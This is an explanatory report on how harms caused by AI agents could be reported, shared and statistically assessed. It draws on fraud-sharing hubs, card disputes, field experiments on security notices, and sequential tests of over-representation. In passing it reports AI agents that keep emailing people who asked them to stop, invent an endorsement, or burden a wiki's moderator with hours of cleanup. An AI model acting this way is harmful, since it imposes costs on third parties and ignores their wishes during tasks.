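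American law mostly removes obstacles to sharing without requiring it. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks and other financial institutions that register with the Treasury exchange information about suspected money laundering, including the proceeds of fraud, with protection from civil claims. That protection doesn't cover websites or AI developers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies more generally when they share signs of cyberattacks, but only temporarily. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, and the first extension, passed that November, lasted less than three months. Companies can't plan a long-term exchange around a protection that may disappear. Even permanent protection wouldn't give a company a reason to share if it gains nothing by sharing.

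### Card disputes

Card payments have a complaint system that can return a cardholder's money. A cardholder who doesn't recognise a payment, or whose goods never came, complains to the bank that issued the card. The bank can reverse the payment through the card network, and the shop's bank then takes the money back from the shop, often with a fee. The shop can send evidence that the sale was genuine. If the banks still disagree, the card network decides.

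The card networks also know how many payments each shop took, so they can calculate rates. Visa's monitoring programme, introduced in 2025, adds a shop's reported frauds to its disputes and divides the total by its settled payments. An online shop with 10,000 payments, 35 reported frauds and 40 disputes in a month would have a rate of 0.75%. A payment made with a stolen card can count twice, once when the bank reports the fraud and again when it disputes the payment. Shops with high rates may face charges and can eventually lose the ability to take cards, so they have a stronger reason to act than most email senders do.

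The prospect of a refund leads people to complain, but it also makes false complaints profitable. Some customers dispute purchases they did make and keep the goods. Shops can also distort the data. Some services warn a shop of a coming dispute so that it can refund the customer first, and the dispute may then never count against the shop. The shop can thus lower its dispute rate without fixing the cause of the complaints, much like senders who delete complainers from a mailing list, although the shop's customers do get their money back.

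This system doesn't handle purchases by agents well. Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy running shoes for under £100, and it orders a pair in the wrong size that can't be returned. She authorised the agent to pay, so the payment isn't clearly fraudulent. The shoes arrived and matched their description, so the shop did nothing wrong. If her bank rejects the dispute, she bears the loss, and if it accepts, the shop does. The company that made the agent usually isn't a party to the card payment and pays nothing in either case.

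The shop is the receiving party here, but the person who complains is the agent's own user. A rise in disputes caused by careless agents would therefore worsen shops' dispute records. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes that give an agent its own payment credential, tied to its user and the limits the user set. If banks recorded that credential with each dispute, the networks would have all the figures they need to calculate a dispute rate for each company's agents as well as for each shop.

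### Fragments of an agent's behaviour

Evidence from fraud suggests that pooling reports would help most when an agent affects many parties a few times each. APWG found 941 brands under attack in the second quarter of 2026, and half of them faced five attacks or fewer. A company can't tell much from five cases about who is behind them, but a hub that collects every company's cases might.

In the OpenAI incidents of 2026, the evidence was also spread across several parties. The moderator of the German wiki had thousands of account names, researchers later found a dozen more websites with similar activity, and Hugging Face had the hostname of an OpenAI service. A hub could have compared the account names across the sites and, if OpenAI had been a member, passed the hostname on to it. According to Maxwell, no company that develops AI models belonged to any of the surveyed platforms.

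Existing fraud hubs would need some changes before they could handle reports about AI agents. Members can readily block a phishing page because it belongs to a criminal. The agents on the wiki used Microsoft's cloud, so blocking their network addresses could also have shut out innocent customers. When two reports about an agent match, notifying the deployer would be more useful than adding an entry to a blocklist. The hub could use a common contract and traceable submissions, as APWG does, and might avoid the long negotiations that slow down separate agreements. A Meta manager told Salivio that a data-sharing deal between two organisations normally takes two years.

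Banks' motive for sharing data is harder to reproduce in the reporting of AI agent failures. Banks join consortia because fraud costs them money, whereas the wiki's moderator lost only time. If OpenAI had owed the moderator compensation for the tens of hours spent cleaning up, the moderator would have had a reason to find out who was responsible, and OpenAI would have had a reason to look for the problem sooner. But a deployer that must pay for harm also has a reason to make its agents hard to trace. Britain's banks can't easily hide their part in a transfer, because every transfer records both the sending and receiving accounts. An agent's visit to a website leaves no such record of who sent the agent.

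## Field experiments on whether reported parties act

A company can receive an accurate report about its own system and do nothing. Since 2011, researchers have measured how often this happens by finding large numbers of faulty websites and notifying the people responsible for only some of them. The rest serve as a control group, because many faults disappear without a report when owners update their software or close the site.

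### Notices about hacked websites

Criminals often break into ordinary websites and use them to spread malware to visitors. StopBadware, a non-profit that fought this practice, collected reports of such sites from the public. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) used two months of these reports from autumn 2011 to compare three groups of sites. They sent a detailed notice describing the infection for some sites, a minimal notice for others, and no notice for the rest.

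Within a day, 32% of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those that received no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. The detailed notice therefore accounted for the cleanup of about one site in six, and nearly half would probably have been cleaned up without it. Minimal notices had about the same effect as no notice, and a second notice from another source had no additional effect.

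*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) tested whether recipients also pay more attention to a sender they trust. The researchers followed 486 websites infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked computers. They sent notices about 240 of the sites and none about the other 246. The notices had the same wording but came from three senders: an unknown person with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, and StopBadware.

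Asprox's operators changed their methods partway through the experiment, which made infections harder to confirm, so the researchers analysed the two periods separately. In the first, 65% to 81% of the reported sites were clean after 16 days, depending on who sent the report, compared with 35% of the unreported sites. In the second, 44% to 49% of the reported sites were clean, compared with 26% of the unreported ones. The differences between senders were not statistically significant in either period.

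Reputation may still matter. Even in the larger second period, each sender had only about 60 sites, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points. None of the three addresses had a history of sending good reports, and Çetin and colleagues point out that some hosting companies act automatically on notices from reporters they trust.

Each notice went to both the site's owner and its hosting company. Of the 240 notices to owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the site had no abuse@ address, but only one notice to a hosting company bounced. The hosting companies probably did much of the cleaning, and their results varied widely. By the end, all 14 infected sites at InMotion were clean, compared with only about a fifth of the 38 at OVH.

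### Notices that never arrive

A hacked site is already hurting people. A site with an unpatched flaw may never cause any trouble, so its owner has less reason to hurry. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, found 44,790 websites with such flaws and divided them at random into five groups. One group got no notice during the experiment. For the others, the researchers wrote to one of the following:

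- standard addresses at the site, such as webmaster@ and info@
- the contact listed in WHOIS, the public register of domain owners
- the hosting company
- coordinators such as national computer emergency teams

Nearly all the sites ran old versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. After a month, 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3% of those not notified. The difference is tiny, but with groups this large it is very unlikely to be chance. The notices had a larger effect on 925 popular sites whose owners probably hadn't known about the flaws. The repair rate there rose from 2.2% to 12.6%, although a single fix to a shared component accounted for nine of the 93 repairs.

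Most of the reports were lost before anyone read them. Stock and colleagues counted only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%) as successfully received. The real share may be higher, because they never learned what happened to more than half of the notices they sent directly to sites. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. But people who read their security mail are probably more careful than average, so the rate might not be the same if the notices reached everyone else.

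In a second campaign in 2017, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried six kinds of email on more than 24,000 sites (*Didn't You Hear Me?*, 2018). Some sites had old WordPress flaws, and others had accidentally exposed a Git repository, which holds the full history of their source code and can contain passwords. One kind of email included an image that loaded from the researchers' server, so they could see when someone opened the message.

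| Stage | Exposed repositories | WordPress flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sites notified | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Email opened | 490 | 642 |
| Full report then opened | 129 | 96 |
| Flaw then repaired | 96 | 32 |

The table does not count people who read the email without loading the image, or sites whose owners opened only the email but still repaired the flaw. Owners did so at 87 of the sites with exposed repositories. The repair rate was higher than at sites that received no notice, so the email alone evidently prompted some repairs.

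Spam filters and distrust were both obstacles. Recipients opened about 10% of the messages that went to Google's mail servers, compared with 45% at Microsoft's and 37% elsewhere. In a later survey, several owners said they had suspected phishing because they didn't know the sender or didn't want to follow a link. Their answers seem to contradict Çetin and colleagues, but the survey drew only 193 responses, 162 of them from people who had read the report and fixed the flaw. Adding a cryptographic signature to prove who sent the email didn't clearly help.

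The researchers then looked up contacts by hand for owners who hadn't reacted and sent 364 notices by post, phone, social media, web form and email. None of the 91 new emails led anyone to open a report. Phone calls and letters did better, but the effort took about 60 hours and led to 19 repairs, or about three hours of work per repair. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that finding reliable contacts at this scale was still a challenge.

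In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) sent notices to thousands of parties about flaws that included exposed industrial control systems. Notices worked best when they went directly to the WHOIS contact and included the details in the message. Most recipients still did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only part of the problem. Repeat notices didn't help. In the 2017 campaign, a first reminder seemed to prompt more repairs of exposed repositories, but a second had no further effect.

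### A flaw that hosting companies called "by design"

These failures could happen because busy people overlook unexpected email. But the responses to a flaw in shared web hosting suggest that some companies read and understand the report and still refuse to act.

Shared hosting companies often send all their customers' email through the same machines. If the company doesn't check which customer is sending, one customer can send mail in another's name and pass SPF, because the victim's domain record authorises those machines. The forgery would then appear as legitimate mail in DMARC reports. Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023), in *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, found that this let them send email as 6 of the 12 Dutch ministries and about 30% of Dutch municipalities.

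The hosting companies received the first reports of the flaw. One company warned its customers and then blocked the forged mail. Six did not fix the flaw, and most of those either didn't reply or said the system worked as intended. The hosting companies could have solved the problem but had no duty to, and the public bodies, which had a duty to secure their email, couldn't change their suppliers' machines.

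Coordinators sometimes made matters worse. The security service for Dutch municipalities promised to pass on the warning, but three and a half months later it had not emailed any of them. The national response team decided that the flaw wasn't a security problem. When the researchers wrote to the affected organisations themselves, some thanked them and fixed the flaw.

In a second round, van Hove and colleagues wrote to 89 municipalities about a similar weakness in software from the supplier TOPdesk, which each municipality could fix for itself. Half had a policy for handling such reports. Just under 40% of those with a policy fixed the problem, compared with fewer than 30% of those without. This gap is weak evidence that writing a policy helps, because the study had no comparison group of unnotified municipalities, and those with a policy may have had better staff. Some policies were barely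 put into practice. For example, one municipality published a reporting address that nobody outside the organisation could reach.

### Publishing a ranking

The reports in the experiments so far were private, so the public could not see who ignored them. Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas and several colleagues tested what happens when everyone can see which companies send the most spam. Their website, SpamRankings.net, used anti-spam blocklists to measure companies by the spam that other networks had detected. According to the National Science Foundation, which funded the project, the site grouped spam-sending network addresses by owner and compared similar organisations, such as hospitals with other hospitals.

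In *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison*, Tang, Linden and colleagues published spam figures for one group and withheld them for another. Spam from the first group fell by 15.9%. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers did not assign the groups purely at random, so something other than publicity may explain part of the fall.

He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, randomly assigned 7,919 US organisations to three groups. One group received private reports comparing their spam with that of similar organisations, one received reports that the researchers also published, and one received no reports. Publishing the reports reduced spam among organisations that had been sending a lot of it. The researchers found no comparable effect for private reports or for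 organisations that had been sending little spam, which had little to expose or reduce.

*Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* describes a third experiment, which covered 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. The researchers emailed half of the firms their security scores and rankings and also published the same information. Spam from those firms fell significantly compared with the rest. The number of phishing sites on their networks fell only among firms that were not web hosts, and that result was marginally significant. A web host may be reluctant to remove a paying customer's site, whereas a firm loses no revenue by stopping an office computer from sending spam. Because the treated firms got both the email and the publicity, this experiment can't show which of the two worked.

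Companies are unusually easy to rank by how much spam they send, because blocklists count spam from nearly every network in the world without the sender's cooperation. Nothing similar exists for AI agents. A company can also improve its rank by getting its addresses removed from the blocklists, even if it doesn't send less spam.

### Penalties for doing nothing

An internet provider can also restrict a customer's connection until the fault is gone. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied a provider that did this to home customers whose equipment attackers could use against other people. Quarantined customers could reach little besides a page explaining the problem. Of these, 87% fixed it, compared with 76% of customers who got only an email. More than half of the customers who weren't notified also stopped being vulnerable, partly because some of the faulty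 equipment was online only intermittently.

The threat of legal trouble can prompt action even if the sender can't punish anyone. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 4,754 websites with a setting that exposed their owners to liability under data protection law. Of the owners who were notified, 56.6% fixed the setting, compared with 9.2% of owners who weren't notified. The wording and the sender made a large difference. The setting was fixed by 76.3% of owners who were sent letters about compliance from a legal research group, but by only 33.9% of those who were sent emails about privacy from computer scientists. A sender's reputation may therefore matter most when the sender has authority on the particular problem.

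Contracts can oblige companies to act on reports. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, accredits the registrars that sell them. Since 5 April 2024, its amended contracts have required a registrar to act promptly when it has actionable evidence that someone is using one of its domains for phishing, malware or certain related abuses. Spam counts only when it is used to deliver one of the other abuses, so an agent's unwanted sales emails would not count. The companies that run domain endings such as .top have a similar duty.

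ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months of the new rules. It reported that these led to more than 2,700 domains being suspended and more than 350 phishing sites being disabled. In July 2024 it issued a formal breach notice to the company behind .top, partly for failing to deal with phishing reports.

These numbers show that ICANN used its new powers, but they are much weaker evidence that abuse fell than an experiment would be. The duty began for every registrar on the same day, so there are no registrars without it to compare against. Some registrars would have suspended the domains anyway, just as nearly a quarter of the unnotified WordPress sites stopped being vulnerable. Other things also changed in 2024, including Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk email. Criminals may have replaced the 2,700 domains within days. Domains with country endings such as .de are outside these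 contracts and could serve as a rough comparison group, but if criminals moved to them to escape the rules, the comparison would overstate the rules' effect.

A strict duty can also harm people who did nothing wrong. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) estimated from 2021 data that about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of malware domains belonged to legitimate owners whose sites had been hacked. A registrar that suspends such a domain shuts down the victim's whole website and email. The study also found that five registrars accounted for 48% of the domains that criminals had registered themselves, so enforcement could achieve a lot by putting pressure on a few companies.

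### How much difference a notice makes

Subtracting the repairs that happened without a notice shows how much the notices themselves achieved.

| Experiment | Problem | Extra repairs per 100 sites notified |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Old WordPress flaws | 2 to 3 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Old WordPress flaws | 2 to 3 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | New flaws on popular sites | 10 |
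| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed repositories | 11 |
| Vasek and Moore | Malware, detailed notice | 17 |
| Çetin and colleagues | Malware, harder to confirm | 18 to 23 |
| Çetin and colleagues | Malware, easier to confirm | 29 to 46 |
| Maass and colleagues | Legal non-compliance | 47 |

The experiments differ in length, country and date, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences show that notices had the least effect on owners who had already ignored a free software update, and the most effect when the problem was easy to confirm or could lead to a court case against the recipient.

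The evidence for including details in a report is fairly strong. Vasek and Moore tested this directly and found that details help, and Li and colleagues found the same for a different kind of problem. A link to further advice is a poor substitute. In Çetin and colleagues' experiment, few recipients clicked on the link, and site owners who did were no quicker to clean up.

The best contact varies by case. Hosting companies were much easier to reach than owners about malware, but in some other cases contacting owners worked better than contacting national coordinators. In the 2016 WordPress campaign, all four channels produced nearly the same result. The sensible choice is whoever can fix the problem and has a working inbox. For an agent, that might be the deployer, the platform that hosts it or the email service it uses.

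Publicity and penalties seem to be more effective than a better-worded email at getting reported parties to act, although the evidence for each comes from a few settings. Publicity works on organisations with a reputation to lose. Penalties require someone with the power to impose them, such as an internet provider or, under Britain's fraud reimbursement rules, a regulator.

### Would agent deployers behave the same way?

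Most of the reported parties in these studies were negligent or victims themselves. The owner of a hacked website gains nothing from the malware and usually wants it gone, but a deployer whose agent sends 500 unwelcome emails may be gaining customers from them. Fixing the agent could reduce the deployer's sales, so deployers are probably less likely than website owners to act on a polite notice.

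Agent failures are also harder to repair than website flaws. A WordPress owner can install an update and know that the flaw is gone. Someone who reads that their agent invented an endorsement may be unable to reproduce the failure, and changing the agent's instructions might only make it rarer. A developer could have the same trouble with a model.

Some deployers will nonetheless resemble the owners of neglected websites. A small firm may set up an agent, stop monitoring it and leave no working address for complaints. A large AI company, by contrast, has security staff and a public reputation, which should make it easier to reach and more sensitive to rankings. But a company that can understand a warning may still not act on it, as OpenAI's response to its own June alert showed.

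The studies also mostly measured whether recipients repaired the reported fault, not whether they caused fewer faults afterwards, which is more important for agents. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) examined what happened after 41 hosting companies received lists covering more than 28,000 malicious web addresses. The companies cleaned up addresses on the lists, but as a group they showed little sign of getting better at removing malware over the long term. Some improved and others got worse. The study was observational, and the companies had asked for the data, so they were probably keener than most to act on it.

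### An experiment with agent deployers

An email platform with many customers who use agents could settle much of this. Suppose it finds 2,000 deployers whose agents keep writing to people after they have asked them to stop. It divides them at random into five groups of 400:

1. No notice for the first 30 days.
2. A count of complaints.
3. The count, with dates and examples.
4. The same details, with a warning that the platform will limit the agent's email after 14 days.
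5. The same details, with notice that the platform will publish the deployer's complaint rate.

The platform could not use complaints alone to measure success, because a deployer might just remove the people who complained from its mailing list, a practice called list washing, and leave the agent unchanged. It would do better to set up test mailboxes that receive the agents' emails, reply asking the agents to stop, and count how many keep sending. The deployers must not know which mailboxes are tests. If 20% of the first group fix the problem unprompted, groups of 400 would give the platform nearly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in any other group, after allowing for four comparisons.

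Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues*, identify several pitfalls that apply here. Recipients who compare notes may discover the experiment, so deployers who share a consultant should be in the same group. The groups should also have a similar mix of countries and industries. The platform should check that each fault still exists just before it sends the notice, and should tell the first group about the fault when the experiment ends.

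A difficulty specific to agents is that many deployers may use the same model, so all five groups may improve at once if its developer releases a better version halfway through. The platform would see that improvement in the first group, but too few faulty agents might remain to tell which notice worked. The platform should therefore record each agent's model version and start with a failure that deployers can fix themselves. It should also exclude failures that cause serious harm, because leaving 400 deployers uninformed for a month is defensible for unwanted email but not for theft.

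## What can be inferred from voluntary reports

Before a collector warns a deployer or publishes a ranking, it has to judge whether its reports show that one agent does more harm than others. The agent with the most complaints may be error-prone, but it may also just handle more interactions or be easy to complain about.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose websites send a collector 1,000 reports about AI agents in May and 2,000 in June. The total depends on several things that the collector can't see:

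```
reports = harmful actions  × share of them that people report
        + harmless actions × share of them that people report anyway
```

If reports doubled in June, it may be because agents became more harmful, because they made twice as many visits, because a news story told people where to complain, or because more people blamed agents for things that humans did. Some reports may also be deliberate lies. Gmail can calculate a complaint rate because it handles every message its users receive, but nobody counts agents' actions across the web.

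*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which reported incidents rose while the estimated failure rate fell. It estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users raised the subject. Such failures rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations on the subject tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, and anyone relying on them would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, the paper puts only 59% weight on the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation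 fell.

Even vaccine programmes can lack a proper denominator. *National safety monitoring of vaccines*, a review of reports from 2018 and 2019, divided the number of reports by doses distributed or by population because Canada had no national count of doses given. A collector of agent reports would also need a substitute, and might ask a few large hosting companies what share of their agent traffic comes from each agent, which is easier to estimate than the total number of visits.

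### Comparing shares

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) showed what a collector can infer from shares alone. They asked whether any group of people, such as loan applicants of a particular age, sex and race, suffers harm more often than average.

If a group makes up 10% of applicants and files 25% of the reports, its share of reports is 2.5 times its share of the population. Dai and colleagues use β for the level of over-representation that the data establish. Because the group may simply report more readily, they also use the report-to-incident ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of actual harmful events. Reports include false ones, so this ratio can exceed one. They use b for the highest the group's ratio could be relative to the average, so b = 1.5 means at most 1.5 times the average.

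Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for the whole population. Dai and colleagues proved that it is at least β/b. The proof takes a few lines:

```
share of reports ÷ share of population

  = group's reports per person ÷ average reports per person

  = (group's harm rate × group's report-to-incident ratio)
    ÷ (average harm rate × average report-to-incident ratio)

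  = relative risk × (group's ratio ÷ average ratio)
```

The first line is at least β and the last bracket is at most b, so the relative risk is at least β/b. In one of the paper's examples, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.4.

The collector doesn't need to know what share of harms people report, because the result is the same whether they report half or only one in 50, provided that b still holds. This is very useful for studying agents, because most of the harms they cause will probably go unreported. But the method requires knowing b, which can't be determined from the reports.

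### Agent A

The following case adapts a model by Dai and colleagues, who did not apply it to AI agents. Here each group is one agent's visits to websites instead of a set of people. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received. The algebra still works if the collector can assign every visit and every report to an agent.

Suppose agent A makes 20% of all agent visits to websites in a month and accounts for 42% of the reports that websites file. Its share of reports is then 2.1 times its share of visits, so β is 2.1. If A's report-to-incident ratio is at most 1.5 times the average, its relative risk is at least 2.1/1.5, or 1.4, which means its visits cause harm at least 40% more often than the average agent visit.

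Suppose that A gives its name and its deployer's contact details on every visit, while most other agents look like ordinary visitors. A website owner can complain about A in a minute. If another agent does the same damage, the owner may blame a human spammer and report nothing. A's harms might then be three times as likely as average to produce a report, and the lower bound on A's relative risk falls to 0.7. With that bound, A could be safer than average or much more dangerous.

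Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 visits were harmful, a number the collector couldn't know. In every row below, the collector would receive the same 420 reports about A and 580 about the other agents.

| A's report-to-incident ratio, compared with average | Harmful visits by A | A's harm rate | Other agents' harm rate | A's relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2,100 | 10.5% | 3.6% | 2.1 |
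| 1.5 times | 1,400 | 7.0% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| 2.1 times | 1,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 times | 700 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 0.7 |

In the last row, A is safer than the rest but draws nearly three times as many reports per visit. A collector that ranked agents by reports would therefore penalize A's deployer for being open. The deployer could improve its rank by removing A's name, and the collector would then lose the information it needs most.

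### How large might b be?

Vaccine reports suggest that 1.5 may be too optimistic. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* compared reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after the AstraZeneca vaccine. The average was 4.1 reports per million doses, but country rates ranged from 0.93 to 11.59. If the true risk was the same everywhere, the highest country's report-to-incident ratio was about 2.8 times the average. Some of the gap may come from real differences in risk, or from chance, since the disorder is rare. But if A's b were 2.8, its bound would be only 0.75.

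Equal reporting is a more reasonable assumption in some comparisons than in others. *Analyses of reported severe adverse events after immunization with SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* argues that under-reporting is unlikely to vary much between types of vaccine, which amounts to assuming that b is close to one. This is plausible because the same doctors report on all the vaccines, unless publicity singles out one brand. The assumption is less plausible for AI agents, which differ much more in how easily people can recognise them.

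*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to handle reporting behaviour: use the reports as they are, assume a limit on how much reporting varies, or look for outside information, for instance by verifying some of the reports. Verifying reports about one agent would expose false ones, but it wouldn't reveal how many harms caused by other agents nobody reported.

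For a better check, a platform could randomly select 2,000 visits by A and 2,000 by other agents, ask moderators to look for harm, and see which harmful visits had been reported. If about 5% of visits were harmful, each sample would contain around 100 harmful visits, enough to distinguish a threefold difference in reporting rates from no difference. Until somebody does this, it would be fairer to compare A only with other agents that identify themselves just as clearly.

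### What shares can't reveal

If an agent makes 80% of all visits, its share of the reports can be at most 1.25 times its share of visits, even if it causes every harm, because no share can exceed 100%. If a faulty update makes every agent twice as harmful, their shares of the reports may not change at all. A collector therefore also needs some idea of the absolute rate of harm.

Dai and colleagues give a formula for that too, but it requires more assumptions. For agent A it amounts to this:

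```
harm rate = (reports per visit − false-report rate)
            ÷ (share of harms reported − false-report rate)
```

A drew 420 reports in 20,000 visits, or 2.1%. If people report 30% of its harmful visits and none of its harmless ones, its harm rate is 7%. If they also report 1% of its harmless visits, the harm rate is 3.8%. That 1% nearly halves the estimate because harmless visits far outnumber harmful ones.

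### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Reports arrive one at a time, and a collector will want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate is designed to be run once. If the collector repeats it after every report, the chance of at least one false alarm rises far above 5%.

Dai and colleagues use a sequential test, which stays valid however often the collector checks the reports. One version, which works like a bet, can test whether A's share of reports exceeds 30%, or 1.5 times its 20% share of visits. If b is 1.5, a share above 30% is just enough to show that A is more harmful than average.

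1. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets before each report that it will be about A.
2. With a moderate bet, a report about A multiplies the gambler's money by 1.35, and a report about another agent multiplies it by 0.85.
3. If A's true share is exactly 30%, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If the share is lower, the gambler can expect to lose.
4. The chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is then at most 5%, even if the betting never stops. The collector raises an alarm at £20.

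The multipliers are based on a fixed bet to keep the example simple. In Dai and colleagues' version, the size of the bet changes as evidence comes in.

Testing many agents at once produces more false alarms. If a collector tests 50 innocent agents and allows each test a 5% chance of a false alarm, it could expect up to two or three. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.1% limit, so the gambler must reach £1,000 before the collector raises an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 50 agents to at most 5%.

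The correction requires fewer extra reports than one might expect. If A's true share of reports is 42%, the gambler would reach £20 after roughly 95 reports and £1,000 after roughly 220. Small agents are a much bigger problem. An agent that makes 1% of visits and draws 2.1% of reports is just as over-represented as A, but the test would need more than 6,000 reports to show it. A collector should therefore not take the absence of an alarm about a small agent to mean that its record is clean.

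The calculation also assumes that reports arrive independently. If one website files 24 reports in a row about the same episode with A, the gambler's £1 becomes more than £1,300 and the alarm goes off. Dai and colleagues note that other sequential tests can relax this assumption, but it is simpler to count repeated reports from one website about the same episode only once.

### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

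Dai and colleagues tried their method on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination in the United States. COVID-19 vaccines cause rare cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. The researchers analyzed the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

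With β set at 2, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. With β set at 3, it needed 80 reports and identified them on 5 April. It identified boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports with β set at 2. Regulators didn't authorise vaccination for children aged 12 to 15 until about then. A faster test would have identified the young men on 22 February, after 34 reports, but its error guarantee is only approximate for small numbers of reports.

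These dates are impressive, but the researchers already knew to select reports that mentioned myocarditis. In 2021, somebody would first have had to suspect it, perhaps from doctors' early case studies. The test also compares vaccinated groups with one another. Myocarditis is more common in young men even without a vaccine, so their over-representation alone doesn't show how much of it the vaccine caused.

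The mortgage test is a better check on the theory because the researchers knew the true answer. They used 2019 records from three large US lenders, with about 183,000 refused applications and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them in three ways and ran each version 100 times in random order. The table gives the betting test's average number of reports before the first alarm, and the true relative risk of the group it identified.

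| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that actually suffered more harm, even when most reports came from people the lenders had good reason to refuse. However, asking for stronger evidence by raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26, and one of the 100 runs behind the largest figure hadn't finished after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the result.

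The faster test did worse. With β at 1.6 and reports coming mostly from people with poor finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it identified had an average relative risk of only 1.05. This can happen because some groups in that simulation had a report-to-incident ratio 2.7 times the average. Under the β/b formula, a β of 1.6 guaranteed only that their relative risk was at least 0.6. An openly identified agent could also trigger an alarm with little or no added risk.

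### After the alarm

Vaccine regulators treat an unusual pattern of reports as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. One reason for caution is the quality of the reports. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* examined 42 VAERS reports of possible Guillain-Barré syndrome and found that 28 either lacked enough information or didn't fit the standard definition.

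Treating reports as proof of cause can also mislead the public. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of vaccine regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told staff in a memo that vaccination had caused at least 10 of 96 child deaths reported to VAERS. In CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, the physician Jake Scott argues that the memo offered no clinical evidence and that a review by the agency's own scientists doesn't support the claim. Scott accepts that fatal myocarditis after vaccination does occur, though rarely, but disputes that the evidence shows it in these cases.

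The absence of a signal can mislead too. One FDA method checked whether people reported a problem unusually often for one vaccine compared with all vaccines in the VAERS database. During the pandemic, reports about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines dominated that database. The vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris, quoted in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), explains that a problem shared by both vaccines would also raise the rate used for comparison, an effect known as masking. The method failed to flag myocarditis, although other analyses of VAERS and other safety systems found it in 2021. If most agents ran on one developer's model, this kind of comparison could miss a fault in that model for the same reason.

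After an alarm about agent A, investigators would next compare the logs of a sample of its visits with those of similar visits by other agents. They have an advantage over doctors, because a good log can show exactly what the agent did. They may still need the website's records to find out what damage followed.

### Estimating the incidents on nobody's list

Two incomplete lists of incidents can sometimes be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. *An option for measuring maternal mortality in developing countries* used it with two networks of village informants who each recorded deaths. The formula estimates the total number of cases by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of cases on both.

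Suppose platforms know of 120 agent incidents, deployers know of 80, and 24 are on both lists. Deployers then know of 24 of the platforms' 120 incidents, or 20%. If they also know of 20% of all incidents, the estimated total is 80 / 0.2, or 400. The two lists together contain 176 different incidents, so an estimated 224 are on neither.

Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for this and includes a margin of error. For these numbers, it gives an estimate of 391, with a 95% interval from about 280 to 500. That interval accounts only for chance, and the error can be much larger if the method's assumptions are wrong.

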